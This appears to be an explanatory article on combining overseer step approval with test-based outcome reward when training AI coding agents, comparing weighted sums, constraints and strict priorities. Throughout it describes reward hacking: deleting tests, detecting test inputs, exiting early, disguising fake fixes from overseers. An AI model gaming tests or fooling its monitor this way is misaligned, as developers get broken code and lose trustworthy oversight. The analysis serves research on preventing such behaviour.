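# Constraints and strict priorities as alternatives to weighting overseer approval against outcome reward

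## Two training signals and three ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does, instead of giving it correct answers to copy. The system, or agent, observes a situation and picks an action, which partly determines the next situation. The agent receives numerical rewards, and training changes it so that its behaviour brings more reward. Language model developers use this method to train agents that write software, search the web and operate other programs over many steps.

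A developer can score an agent like that on its finished result and on how each step looks to an overseer, who may be a person or another AI model. Developers usually add the two scores, with a fixed weight on one of them. This does little harm while both scores favour the same behaviour. When they don't, the weight determines which behaviour the agent learns, and a small change in the weight can produce a very different agent.

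### How rewards become a policy

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a language-model agent, the policy is a large neural network. Given the task and everything that has happened so far, the network assigns a probability to each possible continuation, such as a line of reasoning, a file edit or a command. Training adjusts these probabilities over repeated rounds. In each round, the agent attempts a task several times, with some randomness in its choices, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward. An update to the network then makes the actions in attempts with higher rewards slightly more probable and the actions in attempts with lower rewards slightly less probable. The next round uses the updated network.

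Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, compares each attempt's score with the average over several attempts at the same prompt. If two attempts out of five succeed and score 1 while the other three score 0, the average is 0.4, so each success gets a credit of +0.6 and each failure a credit of −0.4, usually after some rescaling by the spread of the scores. These numbers are the only measure of quality the update uses, so it strengthens the way a successful attempt worked even if the developer would have hated it.

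In a task with many steps there is also the question of which actions deserve the credit. The standard answer credits an action at step $t$ with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ near 1, an early action gets nearly full credit for a reward that arrives much later. With $\gamma = 0$, it gets credit only for its immediate reward. The optimization horizon is the number of steps over which training counts rewards toward the present action. Training with a horizon of one step is called myopic.

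A household example shows why the horizon matters. A parent promises a child five pounds if the bedroom floor is clear at six o'clock. The quickest way to clear it is to push everything under the bed, but storage boxes fill that space. So the child carries the boxes to the garage at four, pushes the clothes and books under the bed at five, and collects the five pounds at six. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer of the reward would reject if they understood it.

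*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that fit into a single action from multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The bedroom plan is a multi-step hack because moving the boxes earns nothing by itself, but the pile doesn't fit unless the child moves them. If the child learns by crediting the five pounds to the whole afternoon, moving the boxes becomes part of the habit. But if each action is credited only with what it earns immediately, the payment gives the child no reason to move the boxes.

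Suppose the parent also comments on each action as it happens. Carrying boxes to the garage might get a "well done" or a puzzled "what's that for?" The parent says this at four o'clock, before anyone has seen the floor.

### What each signal contributes

Outcome reward is a score for the result the agent achieves, usually given at the end of a task. For coding agents, it mostly comes from software tests. In the usual setup, as *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes it, the agent gets a copy of a real software project and a description of a problem. The problem counts as solved if the agent's work passes a hidden set of tests. No human has to judge the work, so the process is easy to repeat over very many tasks. Outcome reward also doesn't prescribe a method, so the agent can find solutions no one thought of.

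But the tests only partly specify what the developer wants. An agent can delete a test, write code that recognises the test inputs, or make the program exit early and report success. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tools and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model shaped by heavy reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, while the related DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6%. This difference is what one would expect if training on imperfect rewards teaches hacking, though one pair of models can't establish the cause.

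Step approval is a score that an overseer gives to an action when the agent takes it, based on how useful and acceptable the action looks. If one of forty steps was bad, step approval identifies which one, whereas a failed test at the end lowers the score of all forty. Step approval can also reflect things that no test measures, such as whether a command was within the agent's remit. However, it is limited by what the overseer understands. When the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, the move at first looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer scoring moves during the game would probably have marked it down.

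Each signal supplies something the other lacks, and experiments support using both. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task, using school-level arithmetic problems. Models that learned from final answers got about as many answers wrong as models that learned to imitate human-written solutions (23.5% and 22.3%). The reasoning behind right answers differed more. Among models without human-written solutions to imitate, the best one rewarded directly for right answers had a faulty step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for the best one given feedback on each step.

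Those rates are noisy. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both human raters saw it, and 22.8% if it counted when either did. The rate also fell to 5.5%, closing much of the gap, when a learned scoring model replaced the check of the final answer. That model had come to resemble a judge of individual steps, even though its training labels came from final answers.

The more recent *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes training a small language model for agent tasks with both outcome reward and scores for each turn. The turn scores covered criteria such as whether the agent called its tools correctly and whether the turn brought in useful information. During this stage of training, the rate of mistaken actions fell by about 20%, and the overall task score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. These results are compared only with the same model before this stage, so they don't separate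 the effect of the turn scores from that of the outcome reward.

### The three rules

Let $\pi$ stand for a policy. Let $A(\pi)$ be the approval that its steps receive on average, and $R(\pi)$ the outcome reward that it earns on average, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted sum turns the two into one number and maximises that:

$$\max_\pi \; R(\pi) + w\,A(\pi)$$

The weight $w$ is an exchange rate between approval and outcome reward. With $w = 2$, a gain of 0.2 in outcome reward offsets a loss of 0.1 in approval, and a larger gain leaves the policy better off. This holds however low approval already is.

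A constrained method has such a level, the approval limit $c$:

$$\max_\pi \; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(\pi) \ge c$$

Policies with approval below $c$ are excluded, however well they score on the outcome. Among policies that meet the threshold, extra approval gives no advantage. The developer no longer sets a weight, but the usual algorithm for enforcing the constraint adjusts one automatically during training.

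Strict priority is what mathematicians call a lexicographic order, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and consults the second letter only when the first is the same:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^*} R(\pi), \quad \text{where } \Pi^* = \arg\max_\pi A(\pi)$$

The set $\Pi^*$ contains the policies with the highest attainable approval, and outcome reward only breaks ties among them. Exact ties are rare when approval is averaged over thousands of scored steps, so a practical version needs some slack, meaning an amount by which a policy's approval can fall short of the best and still count as tied.

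In all three formulas $A$ is an average, so it can hide a very low score on a single step. An average approval of 0.95 over twenty steps could mean that the overseer scored every step 0.95, or that it scored nineteen steps 1 and one step 0.

The rules can also overlap. During its training on reasoning problems, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for excessive length that was capped at a fixed number $\alpha$. When the basic reward is either 1 or 0 and $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one at any length, so subtracting the penalty has the same effect as a strict order with correctness first. This works because the basic reward takes no values between 0 and 1. Approval comes in finer grades, so giving it the same guaranteed priority would require a very large $w$, greater than the largest possible gain in outcome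 reward divided by the smallest difference in approval.

### Weights in real systems

The coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues uses this kind of weight. Their paper proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that gives an action no credit for later rewards and relies on an overseer's foresight instead. In the experiment, a language model takes two actions per problem. It first writes ten test cases, and a second, fixed model rates the validity and correctness of each from 0 to 1. The first model then writes a program and receives a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 per character of code.

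An appendix states that the test-writing reward is weighted at 0.1 relative to the code reward. In the notation above, the code reward is $R$, the test-writing reward is $A$, and $w = 0.1$. Writing ten worthless tests instead of ten perfect ones lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, as much as failing one test out of ten or writing fifty extra characters of code. Farquhar and colleagues chose their settings so that both MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning would work, without tuning for a particular quantity, and didn't present 0.1 as ideal. A larger weight might not have changed much, since the rating ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, so trivial tests could earn full marks.

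Other developers have varied the weight deliberately. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a mixture of judged steps and final answers, with shares that add up to one. (A share of 0.3 for the steps and 0.7 for the answer corresponds to $w \approx 0.43$.) They tried four mixtures, and scored the results on competition mathematics problems (AIME25) and on a benchmark of tool use:

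| Share of step score | AIME25 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| 0.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

The model scored 43.3 and 33.0 before this training, so training at a share of 0.7 made it worse on both measures.

The best weight doesn't carry over reliably from one model to another. In *OASES* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching, the best weight on step rewards was 0.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.2 for one with 14 billion. Every positive weight tried in the study still beat zero, which suggests that the weight doesn't have to be exact to help.

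Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found less tolerance for mixing the two signals when they trained a very small model on arithmetic problems. Outcome reward alone gave 53.75% correct answers and step rewards alone gave 63.73%, but a mixture of one tenth step reward and nine tenths outcome reward gave 49.3%, less than either. With 1,319 test questions, the sampling error on each figure is about 1.4 points, so the dip is probably real for the models they trained, but ruling out chance variation in training would take repeated runs.

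These experiments judged the weight mainly by success at the task, which is separate from how a weight affects behaviour that an overseer would reject. A small example illustrates that effect.

### Four policies for a coding agent

In this example, training could lead a coding agent to any of four policies. The numbers are hypothetical. True value is the score the developer would give if they knew everything the agent had done.

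| Policy | What the agent does | Approval | Outcome reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | Makes tiny, safe edits and rarely finishes | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Careful | Works in steps that a reviewer can follow, and finishes half its tasks | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain | Finishes somewhat more, with edits that are harder to follow | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hack | Makes the tests pass without fixing the fault | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

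The training process uses only approval and outcome reward. Outcome reward matches true value for timid, careful and plain but is badly wrong for hack, and the error can't be detected from hack's reward of 1.00 alone. The only warning is hack's approval of 0.40, which reflects that the overseer dislikes many of its steps, without necessarily knowing where they lead. All four policies lie on the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, meaning that a switch from any one to another raises one signal and lowers the other. Which policy is chosen therefore depends on the rule that combines the two signals.

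There are four positions on how to combine the two signals. Defenders of the weighted sum say it is simple, ordinary training algorithms can maximise it, and a developer who dislikes the result can change the weight and retrain. Those who favour a constraint would set a minimum level of approval and let the agent maximise outcome reward while meeting it, because they think an acceptable level is easier to specify than a rate for trading approval against reward. Supporters of strict priority would use outcome reward only to break ties in approval, so that no amount of success can make up for a loss of approval. For much more capable future systems, Farquhar and colleagues would stop crediting early actions with later outcomes and rely on the overseer to judge the actions' long-term consequences.

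## The case for keeping a weighted sum

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a tutorial on sequential decision problems, describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives. They are popular partly because they are convenient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights for requirements a developer won't compromise on, but they acknowledge that a weighted sum works with standard training software, adds no extra variables and needs about as much computation per step as training on a single objective.

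They also accept that weights may suit soft preferences, where the developer would give up a little of one thing for enough of another. Readability is often one of these, since most developers would accept code that is slightly harder to follow if the agent fixed many more faults. A minimum approval level fits such preferences badly. If the minimum is 0.8, an approval of 0.799 is unacceptable and 0.801 is fine, though nobody could tell the two apart.

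*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching, shows how a developer can choose a weight by reasoning about the scores. The reward was the quality of the answer plus 0.25 times a score for finding useful material. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so the bonus can separate attempts with similar answers, but a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one. Before choosing 0.25, the researchers tested several weights on thousands of saved attempts and counted how often each would have reversed the ranking by answer quality. The bonus also helps when every attempt at a question fails. If answer quality were the only reward, GRPO would give all the failed attempts zero credit and the agent would learn nothing from them. The weighted sum still favours the attempt that found more useful material.

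### Why every limit has a matching weight

The mathematical case for a weighted sum is that, under certain conditions, any policy that is best under some approval limit is also best under some weighted sum. Under those conditions, choosing the sum for its convenience doesn't rule out any policy that a constraint could find. The argument uses only coin flips between policies and the geometry of a straight line.

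An agent can mix two policies by tossing a biased coin before each task, following $\pi_1$ with probability $p$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. Its expected approval is then $pA(\pi_1) + (1-p)A(\pi_2)$, and its expected outcome reward is the same weighted average of $R(\pi_1)$ and $R(\pi_2)$. (This assumes that the developer averages approval within each task first and then over tasks, so that long tasks don't count for more.) On a chart of outcome reward against approval, varying $p$ from 0 to 1 gives every point on the straight line between the two policies. A set is convex if it contains the line between any two of its points, so the attainable pairs of approval and outcome reward form a convex set.

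Let $f(c)$ be the highest outcome reward available with approval of at least $c$. If a fair coin toss chooses between the best policy for a limit $c_1$ and the best policy for a limit $c_2$, the result has approval of at least the midpoint of $c_1$ and $c_2$, and it earns the average of the two policies' outcome rewards. The best policy for the midpoint must earn at least that much. The same argument works for a biased coin, so the graph of $f$ never falls below a straight line between two of its points. $f$ also never rises as $c$ rises, because a stricter limit only removes options.

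At any point short of its ends, a curve with this shape has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let the slope of that line at $c$ be $-w$, with $w \ge 0$. Then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$R(\pi) \le f(A(\pi)) \le f(c) - w\,(A(\pi) - c),$$

which rearranges to

$$R(\pi) + w\,A(\pi) \le f(c) + w\,c.$$

The best policy under the limit earns $f(c)$ with approval of at least $c$, so its weighted total is at least $f(c) + wc$. No policy can exceed that total, so the constrained optimum also maximises the weighted sum. The matching weight $w$ is the steepness of the trade-off curve at the limit.

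In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved a much more general version, in which the agent may randomise at every step. Rewards depend on a policy in a complicated way, since each action changes the situations that follow. They therefore replaced the policy with its occupation measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. Both signals are weighted totals of these frequencies, and the set of possible frequencies is convex, so the same geometry applies.

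For any weight, the maximum of $R(\pi) + w(A(\pi) - c)$ is an upper bound on the reward a policy can earn while meeting the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best reward such a policy can achieve. Paternain and colleagues showed that this gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. They concluded that weights and limits trace the same trade-off curve. They wanted to justify constrained training and considered a limit much easier to specify than a weight. But a defender of the weighted sum can use the same theorem to argue that a constraint adds no new trade-offs.

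The result can fail when the limit must hold in the worst of several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the duality gap is positive. This may affect a developer who wants approval to stay high under conditions that differ from training.

### The jump and the unreachable policy

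The four hypothetical policies for a coding agent show what this equivalence does and doesn't provide. Their weighted totals at two nearby weights are:

| Weight $w$ | Timid | Careful | Plain | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 1.355 | 1.320 | **1.360** |
| 0.92 | 0.983 | **1.374** | 1.336 | 1.368 |

The hack wins when the weight on approval, $w$, is 0.90, and the careful policy wins when it is 0.92. They tie at $w \approx 0.909$, where the hack's 0.50 advantage in outcome reward equals $w$ times its 0.55 disadvantage in approval. As $w$ rises past that value, the winning policy's approval jumps from 0.40 to 0.95 and its true value from 0 to 0.50.

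On the chart, points with the same weighted total lie on a line with slope $-w$. Maximising the sum means sliding this line upwards as far as it can go while still touching the attainable set. The set's upper boundary includes a straight edge from the hack to the careful policy, with slope −0.909. The line last touches the set at the hack if it is slightly flatter than this edge, at the careful policy if it is slightly steeper, and along the whole edge if the slopes match. A small change in $w$ around 0.909 can therefore switch the answer from one policy to the other without passing through the points between them.

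The combined reward doesn't show that the agent has switched from faking its results to doing the work. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best attainable weighted total is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the weights. In the example, each linear piece belongs to one policy, and its slope is that policy's approval. When the weight on approval reaches 0.909, the slope changes from 0.40 to 0.95, but the total doesn't jump. A developer who watched only the combined reward would see it rise from 1.360 to 1.374 as the agent switched.

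No weight selects the plain policy, because it matches the hack only when $w \ge 1$ and the careful policy only when $w \le 0.667$. At an approval of 0.80, the plain policy earns an outcome reward of 0.60, which puts it below the edge between the other two policies, where the reward is 0.636. If it earned 0.65, it would lie above the edge and win for weights between 0.875 and 1.

The plain policy is on the trade-off curve when the agent must use one of the four policies for every task, but not when it can choose between them at random. An agent that follows the careful policy on eight tasks out of eleven and the hack on the other three has the same approval as plain and a higher outcome reward, so the developer has no reason to prefer plain based on the two measured signals. But the true value of this mixture is only 0.364, compared with 0.60 for plain, because the agent fakes more than a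 quarter of its tasks.

The convexity argument is sound, but it assumes that outcome reward is valuable whatever its source. Constraints rely on the same assumption. If the developer requires an approval of 0.80 and allows randomisation, the constrained optimum is the mixture that includes the hack. An exact constrained method would therefore reject the plain option for the same reason that a weighted sum misses it.

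### What happens when policies tie

The mixture also shows a weakness in the claim that the right weight can replace a limit. At $w = 0.909$, the careful policy, the hack and every blend of the two all maximise the weighted sum, so training on the sum gives the agent no reason to prefer the mixture, which meets the limit exactly. The agent could just as well end at the hack, with an approval of 0.40.

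Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls this mistake the "scalarization fallacy". (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of the tasks in reinforcement learning.) He is arguing against Richard Sutton's idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. His objection is that an ordinary problem with one reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while in a constrained problem the best policy may have to randomise. He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy earns Alice the same on average, so knowing Bob's strategy doesn't help her choose her own. But she is only protected against Bob changing his strategy if she also plays each move a third of the time.

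*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the four researchers who proved the zero-gap theorem, gives an example in which no fixed weights single out the policy that meets the requirements, even though the duality gap is zero. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. Reward at the base has a weight of 1. If both regions have weights below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most the movement rules allow. If one region has the largest weight and it exceeds 1, the agent stays there permanently. If both regions have weights equal to 1, every policy ties.

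*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) similarly concludes that a reward fixed over time can't express a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones.

A defender of the weighted sum can accept all this and point out that corners of the attainable set don't have the problem. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that, in problems with finitely many situations and actions, each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises, and every corner on the trade-off curve is optimal for some set of positive weights. Careful is such a corner, and it is the only optimal policy for any weight between 0.909 and 40. A developer may well prefer corners anyway. Szepesvári himself notes that randomised behaviour is hard to justify to customers, because it makes a system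 harder to explain and to hold to account. In the coding example, a policy between corners would cheat on a fixed share of tasks.

### Deterministic policies and neural networks

The convexity argument relies on randomising between policies, though, so it fails if randomisation is ruled out. The attainable set is then a collection of separate points, and plain is back on the trade-off curve, but no weight selects it. With a limit of 0.80, the best single policy earns 0.60, while the lowest bound from any weighted sum is 0.636, which leaves a duality gap of 0.036.

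Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) made this point in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues agreed, but replied that a trade-off curve may have dips and that no weighting favours the policies inside them. They had in mind trade-offs that someone might want, just as a developer who knew the true values would want the plain option.

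Adding more policies doesn't necessarily fill the dip. In a problem Ramirez and colleagues describe, $x$ can take any value between 0 and $\pi/2$, and the aim is to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Any weight on $\sin x$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which keeps $\sin x$ much further below the limit than necessary. No weight gives the solution, which lies between these two values.

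Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested the problem in a simple game where a submarine collects treasure and is penalized for every move. More distant treasures are worth more, and the game's designers set the values so that the trade-off curve has a dip. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with eleven evenly spaced pairs of weights, repeating the experiment ten times, and weighted sums failed to recover the whole curve. The agents learned tables of values and then took the best-scoring action, so they could not use the coin toss.

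Neural networks are a less clear case. Paternain and colleagues showed that the duality gap stays small if the network can closely imitate any policy, including randomised ones. Their bound on the gap is proportional to the imitation error divided by $1 - \gamma$, so $\gamma = 0.99$ multiplies the error by 100. They conceded that most networks in the research literature don't qualify, because these networks output only the average action and perhaps its spread. A language model is more flexible because it assigns a probability to every possible next word. It could in principle choose between policies at random in its first few words, then follow the one it chose.

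A mixture that can be represented may still not be learned, because the theorem concerns the best possible policy, while training makes small improvements to the current one. If a coding agent never tries the hack during training, it may keep working carefully at weights well below 0.909. If it has already learned to hack, raising the weight above 0.909 may not stop it, because careful attempts may have become too rare for training to reinforce. In practice, the jump could therefore be spread over a range of weights, or happen at a weight that depends on where training began.

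A developer can also reshape the scores before adding them. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) argue that a plain sum lets a high score on one measure hide a dangerously low score on another. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, but counted harmlessness scores below a threshold double and gains above it progressively less. Excluding ties, a larger model acting as judge picked this model over one trained on the ordinary sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% of those on helpfulness.

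A similar change would let the plain policy win at some weights. Suppose any shortfall in approval below 0.70 counts double, every step of the hack scores 0.40, and no step of the other policies scores below 0.70. The hack's approval falls to 0.10, and approval for the other three policies stays the same. The plain policy then wins for weights between 0.571 and 0.667. The training algorithm still maximises one number, but the developer has to choose a threshold and a penalty as well as a weight, and the useful range of weights is narrow.

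### Finding a usable weight

The simplest reply to these objections is to try several weights and keep the best result. A developer needs only one good policy, not every policy on the curve. In the example, timid overtakes careful only when the weight exceeds 40, so careful scores highest over a wide range of weights. Four training runs with weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would produce hack, careful, careful and timid, respectively. The developer would not find plain and would lose 0.10 in true value, which may be acceptable for such a simple method.

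The spacing of the weights affects which results appear. Twenty runs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0 would produce the hack nine times, careful eleven times and timid never. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, observed that evenly spaced weights generally do not give evenly spaced trade-offs, even when the curve has no dips.

A thorough sweep of the weights takes a lot of computation. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested 25 weights with ten random starting points on each of eight simulated robot tasks. With some further comparisons, this took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time. They wanted to map whole trade-off curves, so a developer who needs only one good policy could use far fewer runs. But each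 training run takes much more computation for a large language model than for a simulated robot.

The developer also needs a way to tell which result is best, and neither training signal can provide it. The hack would score highest on outcome reward, and the timid policy would score highest on approval. The weighted totals aren't comparable across runs, since a larger weight on approval raises the total of any policy with positive approval. The developer therefore needs a separate and reliable measure of true value, such as having experts examine the finished code.

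Such a measure may be practical even if it is far too slow for training, because training needs a score for every attempt, while the sweep needs only a sample from each finished policy. If experts examined 20 tasks from each policy, they would expect to find about ten real fixes from the careful policy and none from the hack, so they could easily tell the two apart.

This assumes that the experts recognise fake fixes. Suppose they mistake a share $m$ of the hack's fake fixes for real ones but judge careful's work correctly. The hack then appears to have a true value of $m$, and careful has 0.50. If the experts miss more than half of the fakes, the sweep selects the hack, and examining more tasks only makes that choice more certain.

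The answer can also go out of date when the model changes, as the results in *OASES* suggest. A more capable agent might disguise the same hack well enough to raise its approval from 0.40 to 0.60. The weight at which the choice switches would then rise from 0.909 to about 1.43, so a weight of 1, which had selected careful, would select the hack. At a weight of 6, the hack would win only if its approval rose above about 0.87.

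## The case for making approval a constraint

A developer who picks a weight by trial and error has to decide whether each trained policy's approval is high enough, which requires some idea of what level is enough. Advocates of constraints would have the developer specify this level before training and let an algorithm find the weight that achieves it.

### A level instead of a price

Ramirez and colleagues make this case for deep learning in general. They object, among other things, that a fixed weight doesn't specify the level the developer wants. For the four hypothetical coding policies, a weight of 0.90 leads to an approval of 0.40 and a weight of 0.92 to an approval of 0.95, which a developer couldn't predict from the weights alone. The right weight also depends on units. If the developer scored outcomes from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, every weight would have to be ten times as large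 to produce the same behaviour, while an approval limit of 0.80 would stay the same.

A constrained method also has settings to choose, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that mistakes in them are less serious than choosing the wrong weight. If the algorithm adjusts its multiplier at the wrong speed, it solves the intended problem poorly, whereas a wrong weight can change which problem it solves, even if training works perfectly.

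They also argue that a stated limit makes the developer accountable. Outsiders can check and dispute the claim "This model's average approval is at least 0.80", and a developer who cuts the limit to 0.40 has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a weight from 0.92 to 0.90 looks like routine tuning, though in the example it lets approval fall just as far. Ramirez and colleagues describe an unwritten trade in which a language model that should produce no unsafe responses produces a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness.

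A defender of weights could accept most of this and still train with a weighted sum. The developer could publish a minimum level of approval and refuse to release any model that falls short, so outsiders could check the same claim. The developer would lose only an algorithm that aims at the minimum during training, and would have to train again with a different weight each time a model fell short.

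The remaining argument is that a constraint can reach solutions that no weight can when the problem isn't convex. For example, if the agent can't randomise, a constraint can still reach the plain policy.

Besides soft preferences, Ramirez and colleagues make an exception for proxies with no clear threshold, which they think penalties may suit better. This is a problem for constraining approval, because approval is a proxy for what the agent does to the software, and no fact about the software determines where the limit should be. A limit is easier to defend when low scores have a definite meaning, for example if the overseer scores a step below 0.2 only when the agent had no permission to take it.

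### Decision problems with limits

The mathematical framework for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) describes a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimises one of them subject to limits on the others.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each state and action. For a coding agent, the state is the task plus everything that has happened so far, and an action is the next edit or command. The constrained version adds a second reward function, which here is the overseer's approval of the step, and a threshold, which here is the limit $c$.

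A limit can make randomising necessary, but a little randomness is enough. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with $K$ limits on long-run averages, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar bound for discounted totals. According to *Optimal policies for constrained average‐cost Markov decision processes* (2011), some optimal policy under $m$ limits is a mixture of at most $m + 1$ policies that don't randomise. A single approval limit therefore requires mixing at most two such policies.

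### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve these problems is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; R(\pi) + \lambda\,(A(\pi) - c)$$

This is equivalent to the constrained problem because of how each policy's worst-case total, the lowest total any multiplier can give it, depends on its approval. If a policy has an approval of 0.40 and the limit is 0.80, the bracket equals −0.40, so raising $\lambda$ lowers the total without bound. If a policy's approval is above the limit, any positive $\lambda$ adds to the total, so the lowest total comes from $\lambda = 0$ and equals the outcome reward. The policy with the highest worst-case total is therefore the one that earns the most outcome reward while meeting the limit.

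Training approximates this by alternating two small steps. The policy update holds the multiplier fixed at $\lambda_k$ while the agent attempts a batch of tasks. Each attempt's score is its outcome reward plus $\lambda_k$ times its approval, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on that score. With GRPO, which compares attempts only with each other, the constant $-\lambda_k c$ cancels out, so the limit affects the agent only by changing the multiplier.

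The multiplier update compares the batch's average approval $\hat{A}_k$ with the limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(c - \hat{A}_k)\bigr)$$

The number $\eta$ is the dual step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.80, an approval of 0.40 raises the multiplier by 0.04 and an approval of 0.95 lowers it by 0.015. Setting $\eta$ to zero makes the weight fixed again. Ramirez and colleagues add that a multiplier that never stops rising often means that no policy can meet the limit. In the coding example, the multiplier would keep rising with a limit of 0.97, since even the timid policy only reaches 0.96.

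The standard theory requires the policy to learn faster than the multiplier. A low approval score shows that the multiplier is too small only if the policy has had time to respond to it. Otherwise the score reflects training under an older, smaller multiplier, and the multiplier keeps rising before the policy has adapted to its current value. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), therefore let both step sizes shrink over time, with the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's step going to zero. They proved that training then converges to a policy that meets the limit, though not necessarily the best such policy, provided that every local minimum of the constraint violation also meets the limit. Software can separate the two rates simply by updating the multiplier once after each round of policy updates, as in *Lagrangian Methods*,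 from the documentation of OmniSafe, a library for constrained training.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that this order should be reversed. In his example, an agent chooses between two actions and must take the costly one at least half the time. A fast-learning policy switches entirely to whichever action the current multiplier favours, so it alternates between always and never taking the costly one. In his simulations, only the slower-learning of the policy and the multiplier settled, so he would have the policy learn more slowly.

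The same problem occurs with the four coding policies. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the limit is 0.80, $\eta = 0.1$, and the agent finds the best policy for each new multiplier before the next update. The hack is best at first, so the multiplier rises by 0.04 a round until it reaches 0.92 after 23 rounds. The careful policy is then best, which lowers the multiplier to 0.905 and makes the hack best again. The choices then repeat every eleven rounds, with the careful policy chosen in eight and the hack in three. Average approval over each cycle is exactly 0.80, but approval in any single round is either 0.15 above the limit or 0.40 below it.

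When training stops, the developer is left with one of these two policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that the usual guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. To use that mixture, the developer would have to store them all and draw one at random, which could break the limit badly. Lu and colleagues instead add a small bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the best policy shifts gradually as the multiplier changes. They prove that the final policy gets within any chosen error $\epsilon$ of the optimum after a number of policy updates that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. Under this bound, halving the error takes about eleven times as many updates. The proof applies to small problems with finitely many states, and to policies built on fixed features, which excludes large neural networks.

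Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after training, based on the scores the agent receives in use. They prove that long runs meet the limit and come close to the best possible outcome reward, but their guarantee does not cover a multiplier frozen at any one moment. In the coding example, the agent would work carefully for two or three tasks, until its surplus of approval had pushed the multiplier below 0.909, and then fake the next one.

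### Overshoot and damping

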